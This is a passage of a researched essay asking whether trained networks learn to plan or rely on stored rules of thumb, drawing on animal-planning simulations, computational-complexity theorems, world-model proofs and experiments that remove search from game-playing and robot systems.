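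Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a digger wasp shows how hard it is to recognise planning from outside. The wasp leaves a cricket at the entrance to her burrow, inspects the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, forty times in a row. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. She may have learned from the failures and changed her plan, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that she may only have had another rule for skipping steps that don't work.

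### The case for stored rules of thumb

The main objection is that a large network can store a great many rules of thumb, and using one takes much less computation than planning. With four possible moves at each step, looking six steps ahead can mean examining 4,096 sequences, and each further step multiplies the number by four. Applying a stored rule takes about the same time however far off its benefits are. Developers usually train a network once and run it many times, so it makes sense to do the heavy computation during training. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged this, and thought that for many of the systems of 2019, training would probably produce simply a network of finely tuned rules.

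In their toy model, more training can even reduce the share that learned search contributes. If developers in the example with 100 situations multiply the training budget by a hundred, to 1,000,000 units, without making the situations more varied, the best amount of search stays at 50 units while the contribution of stored rules rises from 75 to 9,975. Search falls from two-fifths of the total to half a percent. More training favours search only if the situations also become more varied, or if the original budget was too small to cover the best amount of search.

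One reply, like Carlsmith's argument from few attempts, relies on novelty. A network that searches can adapt its behaviour the first time it encounters a new situation, whereas stored rules improve only with further training.

Another reply is that a network has limited storage. If a courier company serves 100 addresses, there are about 75 million ways to choose five of them for a day's round, and more than 17 trillion ways to choose ten. No network could hold a separate answer for each ten-stop round. Mathematicians have also proved limits on storage for some idealised tasks.

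But a network can learn one rule for many situations instead of storing a separate answer for each. "Drive to the nearest remaining stop" applies to every round and is shorter than any search procedure. Pressure for compact solutions therefore favours search only when no short rule does well enough. The toy model excludes this possibility by assuming that rules for one situation are useless in every other. The disagreement depends on how far good rules carry over between the situations a system meets, which varies by type of work.

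### Prey that plan and prey that follow habits

Evolution is the only known case of a process without foresight producing planners. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that planning may be a default result of "optimizing anything hard enough". Natural selection favoured organisms only for how well they reproduced, and it eventually produced humans, who plan. Hubinger and colleagues use the same example and contrast humans with plants, which rely on fixed responses. They call the analogy evocative but don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

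*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) uses simulations to investigate when planning would have helped an animal survive. A prey animal has to cross a grid of 15 by 15 squares to reach safety, at least 14 moves away, while a predator hunts it. The predator is on average 1.5 times as fast but doesn't plan. It heads for the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves at random. In some versions, obstacles hide the two animals from each other.

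The planning prey uses Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo did, and simulates up to 5,000 future states before each move. It has a perfect map and an accurate model of how the predator behaves. The habit-following prey picks a complete route at the start and follows it wherever the predator goes. Its routes all come from the planner's successful escapes, and it favours those that have worked before. The researchers chose this arrangement so that a difference in survival would reflect the ability to respond to the predator rather than a difference in what the prey had learned.

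They generated 20 random landscapes at each of ten levels of clutter, and the simulations took the equivalent of 35 years on a single computer. In open landscapes and in densely packed ones, the survival rates of the two kinds of prey were statistically indistinguishable. At middling levels of clutter, prey that planned survived far more often, and chance would produce so large a difference less than once in 10,000 times. *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2019), an earlier conference paper, plotted average survival at different levels of clutter on a scale from 10% to 50%, so even prey that planned died in roughly half of the hunts or more.

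The routes the prey took explain this pattern. In the open, successful prey kept to the edges of the grid, and in dense clutter there were only one or two ways through. Once the planner had found such a route, repeating it without further planning worked just as well, which is a very simple form of amortisation. In landscapes that mixed open ground with patches of cover, like a savanna, many routes were possible and the right one depended on where the predator went. Prey that planned could hide behind obstacles and wait for openings, while prey following a fixed route could not. MacIver compared this terrain to a chess board in Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020).

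Planning also needed good information. When the researchers shortened the planning prey's sight in the patchy landscapes, it often didn't know where the predator was, so it did no better than a habit-following animal with normal sight.

The result most relevant to automation concerns a prey animal that followed habits in sheltered areas and planned when it was about to cross exposed ground. In the 2019 version, it spent 75–85% of its time on habit, and its survival rate was only 9% lower than with constant planning. A job may therefore need planning at a few critical points and run on stored rules for the rest. If so, planning would take fewer resources than people assume when they object that it takes too many.

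However, programmers wrote both kinds of prey in these simulations, and neither evolved. The experiment is therefore evidence that planning would have been useful in some landscapes, but not that natural selection would have produced it. Mugan and MacIver also say that no animal could plan the way the simulated planner did, and they treat its performance as an upper limit.

Reptiles are an awkward case for the theory. Many have good eyesight and live in the same landscapes as mammals and birds, but there is less evidence that they plan. Perhaps nobody has studied them enough, or they are too close to the ground to see far. Mugan and MacIver lean toward a third explanation, that reptile brains can't do enough computation. Warm-blooded animals weighing over a kilogram have brains 10 to 40 times heavier, relative to body size, than those of cold-blooded animals, and warmth makes the brain run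 faster. If this is right, a task that rewards planning won't produce it unless the system also has enough computing power when it acts, as Hubinger and colleagues argued for neural networks.

### How far training resembles evolution

Evolution and training both keep what works, regardless of how it works, and both mostly proceed by small changes. Evolution produced planning in some mammals, so this kind of process can produce a planner. It may have done so more than once, since jumping spiders, which are only distantly related to mammals, show some evidence of planning when they stalk their prey. But most species have survived without planning, so these examples don't show that selection in general is likely to produce it.

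One difference between evolution and training makes planning less likely in networks. Evolution can't set each of a brain's connections individually, because the human genome has only about three billion letters and the brain has at least 100 trillion connections. Genes therefore have to describe the brain in a compressed form. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck may have favoured search as a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. Training avoids the bottleneck by setting each of a network's numbers directly, although the network's limited size still creates some pressure to compress.

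Evolution also produced animals that learn. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's view that the brain consists of a subsystem that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that supplies goals and rewards. On this view, evolution did something closer to designing a training process, and training a network resembles an animal's learning during its lifetime. A network can get vastly more practice than an animal and can fail without dying, so it has more opportunity to learn good rules of thumb and may need to plan less often.

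The resemblance also depends on what developers train a system to do. Predicting a fixed text is unlike escaping from a predator, because the text doesn't react to the prediction. The resemblance is closer when developers reward an agent for completing long tasks in which software, customers or competitors respond to what it does. A fixed sequence of steps can fail in such tasks for the same reason a fixed route failed in the patchy landscapes.

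## What mathematics says about acting well without planning

The simplest way for a system to act well without planning is to store a list of what to do in each situation. Such a list can be long, even for a box-pushing puzzle like Sokoban. In a layout with 30 open squares, four identical boxes and one player, the boxes can occupy 27,405 different sets of squares and the player can stand on any of the other 26, which makes 27,405 × 26 = 712,530 positions.

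A table of correct moves needs an entry for every winnable position that can come up in play, and it becomes useless when a wall or a target moves. There are about 1.6 billion billion ways to choose 30 open squares on an 8-by-8 board, although many of these layouts would make hopeless puzzles. The rules fit in a few lines, and a planner can use them on any layout if it has time to search.

Nobody would seriously build that table. The harder question is whether a policy much smaller than the table and much faster than a search could still play as well.

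### The dispute over universal plans

In 1987 the AI researcher Marcel Schoppers proposed giving a robot a "universal plan", which stores an action for every situation the robot could meet. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, used a counting argument to object that such plans would be impossibly large.

Suppose a robot has 20 sensors, each on or off, and only has to decide whether to act. The sensors can give $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 combinations of readings. A universal plan assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible plans. Ginsberg then counted the electronic circuits that could hold a plan. With $g$ gates, $n$ sensors and $a$ outputs, there are at most $16^g(g+n)^{2g+a}$ ways to wire a circuit. The two counts are equal at about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40. Almost all plans need a circuit at least roughly that big.

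Ginsberg's example was a set of nine lettered blocks that a robot has to stack to spell "fruitcake". There are more than 362,880 arrangements to prepare for. He also imagined a baby who keeps moving the blocks. A person might respond by carrying two blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, but would think of this only after the trouble started. Ginsberg objected to a robot that could never stop and think, though he did not object to preparing for all the likely situations, and he thought stored plans suited tasks like playing a video game.

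David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that the same count would show that vision is impossible, because there are far more possible million-pixel pictures than any circuit could handle one by one. He pointed out that the count applies to arbitrary functions, whereas real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. A system can also keep a little memory, which Ginsberg's universal plans lacked.

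To demonstrate this, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in a day. It copies a stack of lettered blocks, and he showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$ arrangements. Blockhead keeps track of a few places in the scene with movable markers. It marks the bottom block of the model stack, finds another block with the same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place and goes up one level. A circuit of 152 gates controls this. Blockhead has no world model and doesn't compare alternatives, but it acts correctly in every arrangement.

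The 152 gates exclude the visual system, which had direct access to the program's own record of the blocks. Also, putting a block on the table never makes the stack impossible to build. In Sokoban, by contrast, the player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can lose the game, and choosing moves by the next useful step alone is much riskier. Chapman agreed that many tasks require making and using plans, though he thought researchers had misunderstood how people do it.

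*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that cover every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning. Storing earlier results is amortisation, which the counting argument does not rule out.

Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) addressed the dispute with a theorem in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. They called a universal plan small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. They proved that no small, fast universal plan can reach the goal in every solvable planning problem unless the "polynomial hierarchy" collapses, which would contradict a widely held conjecture in the theory of computation.

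The proof encodes logic puzzles as planning problems. Solving one of these puzzles means assigning true or false to each of $n$ variables so that a list of conditions is satisfied. Jonsson and Bäckström described a single planning domain for each $n$, in which the starting position records the conditions and the actions set variables or mark conditions as satisfied. No solution takes more than $8n^3 + 2n$ actions, or 8,020 for ten variables. Anyone with a small, fast universal plan could use it to solve every such puzzle quickly, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

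The problem becomes easy if the program doesn't have to be both small and fast. An enormous table gives fast answers. A small, slow program can work out a complete plan at every step, carry out the first action and discard the rest, but that program is a planner. The theorem doesn't show that planning beats stored rules when both have the same running time, because a planner under that limit would fail on the same problems. A planner's advantage is that it can take longer on hard problems.

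Jonsson and Bäckström also describe a 1994 result by Bart Selman that helps explain Blockhead. Selman proved, under a similar conjecture, that some goals in the world of stacked blocks have no small, fast universal plan that always finds the shortest solution. Blockhead finds a solution, but not necessarily the shortest. So work may need planning when people care about cost or speed, even if a simple rule would eventually get it done.

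### Simple rules with a complicated best policy

These results concern circuits and tables. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) proves a similar result for neural networks by constructing an environment with very simple rules but a very complicated best policy.

The state is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and there are two actions:

$$f(s,0) = 2s \bmod 1, \qquad f(s,1) = (2s + 2^{-H}) \bmod 1$$

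Here "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part, and $H$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. In binary, doubling a number shifts its digits one place to the left. Action 0 does only this, and action 1 also adds 1 in place $H$. The system earns a point whenever the first digit is 1, and action 1 carries a small penalty.

Suppose $H$ is 4 and the state is 0.10110. Action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 leads to 0.0111. The extra 1 moves left with each step and earns a point when it reaches the front, which outweighs the penalty for taking action 1. If the fifth digit were already 1, action 0 would be better. In general, the best policy is to take action 1 exactly when digit $H+1$ is 0.

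That digit flips repeatedly as $s$ goes from 0 to 1, and the best action flips with it. The policy therefore divides the line into $2^{H+1}$ pieces, which is 32 when $H$ is 4 and more than two million when $H$ is 20. A graph of the rules has at most three straight pieces for each action. Dong and colleagues proved that a network with a fixed number of layers must become exponentially wide as $H$ grows to earn even 92% of the best possible reward. A planner needs only the rules, and each extra step it looks ahead doubles the number of pieces its policy can have.

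But the policy is complicated only for a network built from straight-line pieces. A program that can read binary digits needs just one line, "check digit $H+1$", which involves no prediction. A network with more layers can also represent the policy more easily, since each layer can multiply the number of pieces. It could approximate the digit shifts one after another, which comes close to running the rules forward. Dong and colleagues also note the reverse case, in which an environment has very complicated rules that hardly affect the reward. A lift, for instance, can serve its passengers well without modelling their conversations.

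### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Both sides of the 1989 dispute considered systems with a single goal. A general worker gets many different instructions, so it has more need to know how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which succeeds at enough goals must have a world model encoded in its policy, even if its designers never gave it one.

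Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. $P$ is the fixed probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, each of which might be to reach a certain state eventually or at the next step. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine, by getting a series of actions right, or to find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a failure rate $d$ if it achieves every goal of this size at least $1-d$ times as often as the best possible agent would. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $d = 0.5$ must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

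The proof works by giving the agent a choice. For example, suppose a warehouse robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer doesn't know this figure. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a red button and then have the door open on at most $k$ of the next ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open on more than $k$ of them. The chances of success are as follows:

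| $k$ | Red: at most $k$ openings | Blue: more than $k$ openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

A robot with a low failure rate has to press blue when $k$ is 6, because red would succeed only about half as often. When $k$ is 7 it has to press red. The observer sees the robot switch between 6 and 7 and concludes that the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes, without ever watching the door. Longer sequences give a finer estimate. For a deterministic agent, one that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

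$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-d)}}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most about 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for an agent with $d = 0.5$. Lowering this bound to 0.01 takes $n = 5{,}001$, even for a perfect agent. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If $P$ is 0.001, the error at $n = 101$ can be more than four times $P$, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard and contain almost no information about unlikely accidents.

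A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the next state. Even if these agents are perfect, their choices put no limits on any of the probabilities. Such an agent might push a door instead of pulling it because pushing works more often, but the chances of success could be 2% and 1%, or 99% and 98%. According to this result, a world model becomes necessary only when work involves several steps.

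*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. If the agent can choose at random, $d$ must be below one half, because at $d = 0.5$ the warehouse robot could toss a coin between the buttons every time and still meet the standard, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. The paper also shows that a simpler set of goals, with only two alternatives in each, is enough for the proof.

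The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds, as Cifuentes explains. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so after the first choice, moving at random is an optimal way to achieve them. The only skill an agent needs is working out which alternative is more likely. The goals also refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal while knowing nothing about its surroundings.

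### What the theorem leaves open

The conference version is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is closer than "need" to what the theorem proves. Richens and colleagues write that the theorem establishes the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". Someone could train a network on a planner's answers to a wide range of goals until it met the theorem's standard. An observer could then recover the probabilities from the network's choices, even if it never compared two courses of action.

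Such a network is unlikely to simply memorise its answers, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, as Cifuentes notes, and no table could hold a response to each. A general agent has to compute its responses from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This makes planning more plausible in a general agent than in one with a single job, but doesn't prove that a general agent plans, because a compact set of good rules might also be enough.

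An agent's behaviour on a single job can contain little information about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that collects rewards for being in certain states. If there are $n$ states and $m$ actions, learning which policy is best gives an observer exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and five actions, the best policy is one choice out of five in each state, which gives about 46 bits. A full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities.

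The same researchers discuss the theorem of Richens and colleagues in an explainer, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*. They observe that the theorem's goals are unusual, because they involve making the same move between two states many times, and that an agent can achieve many ordinary goals with partial knowledge. They also doubt that an agent whose actions contain information about the world must have anything worth calling a world model.

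Following a fixed routine can greatly reduce what a system needs to represent. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with a hidden switch. One action resets it to on or off at random, another leaves it alone, and the system gets an unreliable reading after each action. A system that keeps leaving the switch alone can keep gathering evidence about it, so a model that covers every possible series of actions needs infinitely many states. If a controller always resets the switch after leaving it alone once or twice, a model of what can happen under that routine needs only five states, plus one to mark actions the controller never takes.

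A planner has to predict the results of actions it may decide against, so the five-state model would be little help in considering other routines. A company that only ever wants this routine would lose nothing by using the five-state model. This is another reason planning should matter more for varied work than for repetitive work.

Other critics doubt that real agents meet the theorem's conditions. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that any imperfect agent that is deterministic and has no memory will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 if its goals can be long enough. This can happen because small shortfalls compound. An agent that is 99% as good as the best one at each sub-goal is only 37% as good over 100 of them, and less than 1% as good over 500. The theorem's estimates improve as goals get longer, but such an agent also falls further behind the best one.

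Richens and colleagues gave a partial answer in their original paper. Their proof uses only a small set of goals, so it still holds if an agent fails badly at others. They also trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which made the guarantee worthless, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

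Lu and colleagues propose testing an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. For $n = 101$ and $P = 0.5$, their bound on the error is about 0.005 for a perfect agent, compared with 0.07 from the original theorem. At $d = 0.1$ it is about 0.04, roughly half the original bound, but at $d = 0.4$ it exceeds 0.5 and is useless. The tester must also know the true probability in advance, so the procedure can check whether an agent understands a critical step, such as submitting a payment form, but can't reveal how an unfamiliar environment works.

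### How much one forward pass can compute

An accurate world model is of limited use for planning if the system has too few steps of computation to work through it. Garfinkel made this point when he doubted that a single forward pass could search very far. Computer scientists have since proved limits for transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. Each layer of a transformer processes all the words of the input at once, but the layers run one after another and their number is fixed.

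Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that if a transformer stores its numbers with limited precision, a circuit of fixed depth can do anything the transformer can do in one forward pass. Such circuits can add, multiply and count, but most complexity theorists believe that these circuits can't follow every chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before. For example, if a ball is under one of five cups and somebody describes a long enough series of swaps, no transformer of fixed depth should be able to report reliably, in a single pass, where the ball ends up.

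The limit is less severe than it first appears, because a network can combine steps in pairs. One layer or group of layers works out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of 3 and 4, and so on, at the same time. The next combines these results into blocks of four. Ten rounds cover 1,024 swaps, and twenty cover more than a million. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve problems of this kind if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Such a transformer can also decide whether a route exists between two points on a map, a basic part of many planning problems.

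Comparing alternatives may require even less depth. A network could in principle calculate the lengths of the courier's 120 possible routes side by side and then pick the shortest. This counts as planning but requires few steps in sequence, so Garfinkel's claim that a search needs a huge number of layers is too strong for small problems. However, the network needs space for every route, and the number of routes grows quickly as stops are added. The pairing method also works only if the whole map is in the input, and a Sokoban player sees the layout but not a map of how its 712,530 positions connect.

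Written reasoning relaxes the limit on steps, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how much this adds. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the ball under the cups, given a small change to the standard design. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

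In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern when they trained small transformers on several tasks, including combining rearrangements of five objects, much like the cups. Networks with few layers did far better when they wrote out the intermediate results.

Apart from that experiment, these results describe what a transformer could compute if training found the ideal weights. They don't show that training will find them, and it takes experiments to learn how well models trained to reason in writing actually plan. Even a long written answer isn't always enough. In 1997, Joseph Culberson proved that Sokoban on boards of unlimited size is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If the usual conjectures are right, no method that has to finish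 in polynomial time can solve every Sokoban level, even if it plans explicitly.

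## The same system with and without a planner

The theorems establish limits on what a small, fast policy can do, but they don't show how much a planner adds to the systems people have built. Researchers can measure that by switching off a trained system's explicit planner and comparing performance with and without it. Games suit this experiment because every match has a clear result and the rules give the planner an accurate world model.

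### Go with the search switched off

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. The AI company DeepMind announced the program in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives the details. Given a position, the program's neural network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A Monte Carlo tree search uses both to select which continuations to examine.

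The search keeps three numbers for each move $a$ from a position $s$. $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average estimate for the positions that followed. Each simulated line of play takes the moves with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program favours the move it has tried most often.

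Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3. The search has tried A 11 times, with an average of 0.48, and B twice, with an average of 0.45. If the constant of proportionality is 1, A's total is 0.48 + 0.6/12 = 0.53 and B's is 0.45 + 0.3/3 = 0.55, so the search tries B next. This way, the search can find moves that the network underrated without spending much time on very weak ones.

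The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo scale, on which only the differences between ratings matter. A player with rating $R$ who meets an opponent with rating $R'$ has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R'-R)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%.

In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, which played its most probable move, reached 3,055. The Elo formula converts this gap of 2,130 points into an expected score for the network of about 1 in 211,000. That extrapolates the formula far beyond what a tournament can check, so the figure is best read as meaning that the network would almost never win.

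The network alone was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. But it had learned from a planner, because AlphaGo Zero searched before each move throughout training, and the training process adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search therefore show what search adds to a network already trained using search.

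### What search is worth in poker and Hex

A planner uses computing time on every move, so a developer might prefer to put more resources into training instead. Noam Brown, who built several leading poker programs, has argued that this is often the wrong choice. His Stanford lecture slides (2026) say that the annual competition between poker programs had become a race to build bigger models. In 2015 Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico lost an 80,000-hand match against four top professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of two forced bets that start a hand.) Two years later the university's next program, Libratus, beat four professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*.

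The poker program Libratus combined stored answers with planning. It computed a "blueprint" strategy in advance for a simplified version of the game, as Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The blueprint was detailed for the early rounds but only approximate for the later ones. When play reached a later round, Libratus built a more detailed model of that part of the game and solved it in real time.

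Hidden cards make search harder in poker than in Go. Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* explains the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which wins and losses involving scissors count double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does the same, all three choices are worth zero on average, so a search that scores each choice separately can't distinguish this strategy from playing rock 80% of the time and the others 10% each. But an opponent who noticed the extra rocks could always play paper and win 0.6 points per round on average. A poker planner therefore has to consider what its whole strategy reveals as well as the hand it holds.

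The swing of nearly 24 big blinds between the two matches doesn't measure the effect of search alone, because Claudico and Libratus differed in other ways. The difference in training costs between Libratus and Pluribus is also only suggestive, because both programs searched and they played different forms of the game. Libratus needed about $100,000 worth of computing. Pluribus, which searched only a limited distance ahead, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 after training that cost less than $150.

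Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a set of notes on a 2025 interview with Noam Brown, equates one unit of computation at the time of action with making a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. This is a rule of thumb about AI reasoning, not the result of a controlled experiment. Brown warned in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that the methods behind the gains in poker and Go were "relatively domain specific".

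Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured more carefully how much search extra training can replace. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. For some of the networks on the largest board, he varied the search from 1 position to 512. With ten times as much computation in training, a network could play equally well using about one-fifteenth as much during play. This trade-off held until almost no search was left.

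Jones had thought of computation during play as much less demanding than computation during training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's moves in every position that might come up.

Whether extra training saves money depends on how many decisions the system will make. Suppose, for illustration, that training costs $1 million and each decision costs 15 cents. At Jones's exchange rate, spending $10 million on training instead would cut the cost of a decision to 1 cent. The extra $9 million would pay for itself after about 64 million decisions. A system that routes parcels might make that many, but one that chooses factory sites would not.

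Jones's rate favours search much less than the figure in Latent Space's notes does. This may be because 9-by-9 Hex is small enough for a well-trained network to play almost perfectly, while poker has far too many situations for any blueprint to cover in detail. Neither source shows what happens when developers also leave planning out of training; all of Jones's networks learned from a search of 64 positions.

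### Planning in training and planning in use

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses of planning in MuZero, which learns its own world model. They tested it on eight tasks: Go on a 9-by-9 board, Sokoban, three maze and adventure video games, and three simulated control problems, including Acrobot, where the goal is to swing a jointed pendulum upright.

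Search can help training by providing better answers for the network to imitate. It can also choose the moves during practice, so that the system learns from the situations that good play leads to. Hamrick and colleagues switched these two uses on and off separately. They report scores on a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is the full system.

| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
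|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to provide answers to imitate | 68.5% |
| Only to choose moves in practice | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of planning came during training, so in most of the tasks a developer could have removed the search afterward and lost little. Networks that learned from a search only two steps deep did reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go.

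Go and Acrobot were exceptions where search after training was crucial, so the huge gap between AlphaGo Zero's two ratings is a poor guide to what a planner would add elsewhere. But the experiment doesn't show that most jobs don't need a planner. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that many popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, don't require much sophisticated reasoning. They also trained a separate system for each task, whereas a general-purpose AI worker would have to switch between many tasks.

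### Chess networks that learned from a search

Chess shows how much of a planner's skill a network can learn. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, played with and without search. Each program has a policy output, which proposes moves, and a value output, which estimates who is winning. A program can play from the value output by scoring the position after each legal move and choosing the move that scores best.

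| Program | Policy only | Value only | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

By the Elo formula, either value output playing alone would have an expected score of 6–7% against the same program with search. The gap is large, but much smaller than the one in Go.

The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2,299 in this tournament. The label "grandmaster" comes from its rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that it may have been rated higher against people because they resign lost games that the network would have struggled to win, and because other programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The two ratings are also hard to compare because they come from different groups of players.

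Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the label. They point out that ratings from fast online games are much higher than ratings from games at a physical board, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow pace of classical chess.

The network predicts the chance of winning after each legal move, usually about 30 of them, and a program plays the move with the highest predicted chance. This is at most planning one move deep, because nothing outside the network works out how the game would continue.

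Most of the planning happened before the network played a game. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds on each move in the training data, which would take a single processor 24 years in all. The network didn't simply memorise the results, since only about 1% of the puzzle positions in its tests had appeared in training.

Removing the search used during play moved the planning into training, as with the amortised courier. A company that wants to automate a job this way needs a planner or people that can already do the job well and supply a great many examples.

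Developers still make the best chess networks that play without search by training them to imitate search. The strongest, according to Miłosz and colleagues, is Leela's Chessformer, which learned to predict how often a tree search visited each move. They trained it further through games against itself, without any tree search. After about 2,000 steps of this training, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and the share of forced four-move checkmates it found rose from 77% to 81%. Its overall playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

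The extra training mostly fixed problems the original network had nearly solved, and it recovered no solution to which that network had given a probability below about 5%. Training without search thus improved the ranking of moves that the earlier search had kept as candidates, but didn't find the ones it had ruled out. A longer run might do better.

Researchers have found evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's networks, so "without search" means only that the program around the network doesn't search. The strongest chess programs still have an explicit planner. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both using search, on a scale that isn't comparable with the tournament's.

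### Robots that plan with learned world models

Chess and Go have exact rules, but a robot usually has to plan with a world model learned from data. A Stanford student's *CS224R Final Report* compares the same robot policy with and without a planner on a simulated block-insertion task. The policy succeeded 34% of the time alone and 48% with a planner that used a learned world model. Planning with a perfect model of the simulation nearly doubled the policy's success rate. The comparison is clean, but it covers only one task.

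*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more elaborate planner, ID-WM, on several simulated tasks. In the hardest task, an agent has to push a T-shaped block to a target position and end at a target position itself.

ID-WM plans in two stages. One world model generates situations that the agent could reach within 25 time steps, and the planner searches for a chain of five such situations that ends near the goal. A second world model predicts the effects of individual actions, and the planner uses these predictions to find actions that lead from each situation to the next. After carrying out the plan, ID-WM observes its new situation and plans again, up to 15 times.

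One baseline is an imitation policy, which learned to copy recorded behaviour and doesn't plan. Another is a planner with a single world model, which has to search through individual actions all the way to the goal. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | Imitation | Single-level planner | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized maze | 80% | 97% | 99% |
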